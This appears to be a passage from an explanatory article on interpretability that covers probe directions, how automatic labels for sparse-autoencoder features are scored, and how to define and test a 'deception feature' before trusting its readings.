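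Even the improved labels don't fully explain how the network chooses moves. In the second half of the game, it often identified all the legal moves before the layer where the probes could recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a simpler method when few squares are empty, although editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later tested the wider claim that models trained on move sequences learn the board, using a method meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier work.

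### What directions owe to words

A supervised direction is only as well defined as the examples used to compute it. For example, a researcher looking for a happiness direction might have three equally large groups of texts: clearly happy ones with an average activation of (2, 1), clearly unhappy ones with an average of (0, 0), and bittersweet ones with an average of (1, 2). If the researcher counts the bittersweet texts as happy, the happy average is (1.5, 1.5) and the difference in means is (1.5, 1.5). If the researcher counts them as unhappy, the unhappy average is (0.5, 1) and the difference in means is (1.5, 0). These two directions are 45 degrees apart, and the choice between them depends on what "happy" means. The word's vagueness therefore still affects the direction, but it is harder to notice because either direction gives every new text an exact number.

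Unsupervised methods avoid this problem because nobody has to sort the training texts. But the directions they find mean nothing to people until someone describes them. A reading of 3.2 on entry 4405 doesn't help an auditor decide whether a model is safe. The auditor also needs words to search a dictionary of over a hundred thousand entries. McCann's figures look better given these needs, since labels averaging three words narrowed 722 entries to the equivalent of about seven.

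A shortlist made from descriptions still needs checking against examples. In *AxBench*, autoencoder features chosen by description detected concepts much less well than features chosen with labelled examples, so some descriptions were evidently poor guides.

A direction can give an exact number without measuring the right thing. A measurement is precise if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a probe trained on lies that a model told under instruction could give a reading of 3.172 every time someone ran it on the same text, but it might not be a valid measure of deception in a business negotiation. To find out, researchers would have to decide what counts as deception, including whether leaving out an embarrassing fact does, and then test the probe on examples that fit that decision.

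In Lampinen and colleagues' study, for example, a conversation reversed the factuality direction's readings on questions about chakras without making them less exact. The researchers noticed the reversal because they had defined the true answers independently of the direction. Lee and colleagues list such a definition among the requirements for a testable claim about linear representation. The definition can't come from the vector, because the test is whether the vector matches it.

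### How researchers score labels

People who need labels also need ways to tell good ones from bad. Most automatic labelling follows a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model writes a label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, and a test then measures how well the label predicts where the feature is active.

In simulation scoring, a language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token. The score depends on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If the actual values are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and the predictions are 0, 0, 5 and 10, the correlation is perfect because correlation ignores overall scale.

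Detection scoring asks for a simpler judgement. A model reads the label and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In a variant called fuzzing, it decides whether a highlighted token is one where the feature is active. Quirke and colleagues gave the judge 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature and calculated the F₁ score:

F₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

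These tests can give a high score to a label that is much too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "equations" but has the label "plural nouns". All 50 active tokens are plural nouns, so a judge would get them right. If 5 of the 50 inactive tokens are also plural nouns, there are 5 false alarms, and F₁ is 100/105, or 0.95. But in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the feature might be active on only 10, while 1,000 are plural nouns. The label would then produce 10 hits and 990 false alarms, for an F₁ of 0.02. McCann notes that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025 to expose such errors by choosing inactive texts similar in meaning to the active ones.

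A label can be wrong even when it scores perfectly, as in an example from Quirke and colleagues. The label described the verb "search" and its variants, in contexts of looking for something, but the feature is not active on "Search" in one of the displayed passages, which contains the book title *God in Search of Man*.

A high fuzzing score doesn't show that a feature matters to the model. Quirke and colleagues grouped features by fuzzing score and removed one group at a time. Removing each group had about the same effect on the model's predictions, except for two groups with very high scores.

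None of these scores can detect descriptive collision. If two features are active on the same test texts and have the same label, they must get the same score. McCann therefore proposes discrimination scoring, which compares each feature with others that are active on many of the same texts. Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and another to plural nouns in recipes. The judge sees two passages, one that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and picks the one that better fits the first feature's label. If that label is "plural nouns", both passages fit and the judge would be right about half the time, whereas "plural nouns in algebra" would let the judge choose correctly.

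McCann has not yet run this test on real labels. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, it would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. A quicker alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009. But this would also lower the score of an accurate label when a model represents the same property in several layers.

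### Labels from outputs and from the vectors themselves

One way to improve labels is to describe what a feature does to the output as well as what activates it. Some of the annotators' labels in McCann's collection already describe effects on the output. "Plural subjects" describes the inputs that activate an entry, while "promotes plural verbs" describes its effect on the next word. Each label applies to 18 entries. In "The keys to the cabinet", an entry labeled "plural subjects" would respond to "keys", and one labeled "promotes plural verbs" would make "are" more likely than "is" as the next word.

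Descriptions based on a feature's inputs often don't match those based on its outputs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite two studies from 2025. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described features by their effects on outputs and found that input-based descriptions did not capture those effects. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely scored highly on both input and output measures. A feature may therefore need two labels, one for monitoring a model and one for steering it. An output label also needs to be based on tests at more than one steering strength, as the "AI self-disclaimer" entry showed.

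Another approach is to have a language model describe the direction itself. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add an entry's decoder vector to a model's activations while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. They scale the vector to a fifth of the average length of the activations where it is added, and train the layers after that point to write a label. They give the model no example texts, so once trained it can label a new dictionary without a search through a large collection of text.

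The researchers' best version was Gemma 3 27B trained on 48,000 labelled entries from Neuronpedia, a public database of autoencoder features. According to a judge model, the trained model's labels for new entries agreed with Neuronpedia's in 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of cases on three test sets, compared with between 1% and 3% before training. The trained model also worked on a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5% and 65.9%. Separate versions trained for later layers did worse. At layer 53, the latest tested, agreement was at most about 27% on two of the three test sets.

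A description can agree with Neuronpedia and still be wrong, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Neuronpedia's labels come from the strongest examples, so the model may have learned the mistakes that direct description was supposed to avoid. The researchers also kept only entries whose examples had a coherent pattern and whose labels were specific, which excluded the hardest cases from the test.

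In some cases the new label was better. Neuronpedia's label for one entry was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model generated "forever", which was consistently the word with the highest activation. But the method can still give two different directions labels that a reader would take to mean the same thing. The model generated "lessons learned" for one entry and "lessons" for another, although their vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of only 0.09.

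### Dividing the work

In the Othello research, people had to think of the verbal labels, and probe readings could then show which labels worked better. People first proposed "black" and "white" as the properties to look for, but linear probes did poorly. People later proposed "mine" and "yours", and both the probes and edits to the activations supported the new labels.

Before looking for a "deception feature", researchers can write down what they count as deception, including whether they count omissions and role-play. They can then collect examples from several kinds of text, estimate a direction, and publish the vector along with the model and layer. To test the label, they should examine low and middle readings as well as the highest, use texts unlike the original examples, and steer the model at more than one strength. If the readings don't match the definition, they have to decide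 whether the direction fails to capture some deception or the label is wrong.

A label can help people find the vector and its evidence. "Difference in means between instructed lies and honest answers, layer 20" is a clumsier label than "the deception feature", but it doesn't imply that researchers have tested the direction on other kinds of deception.
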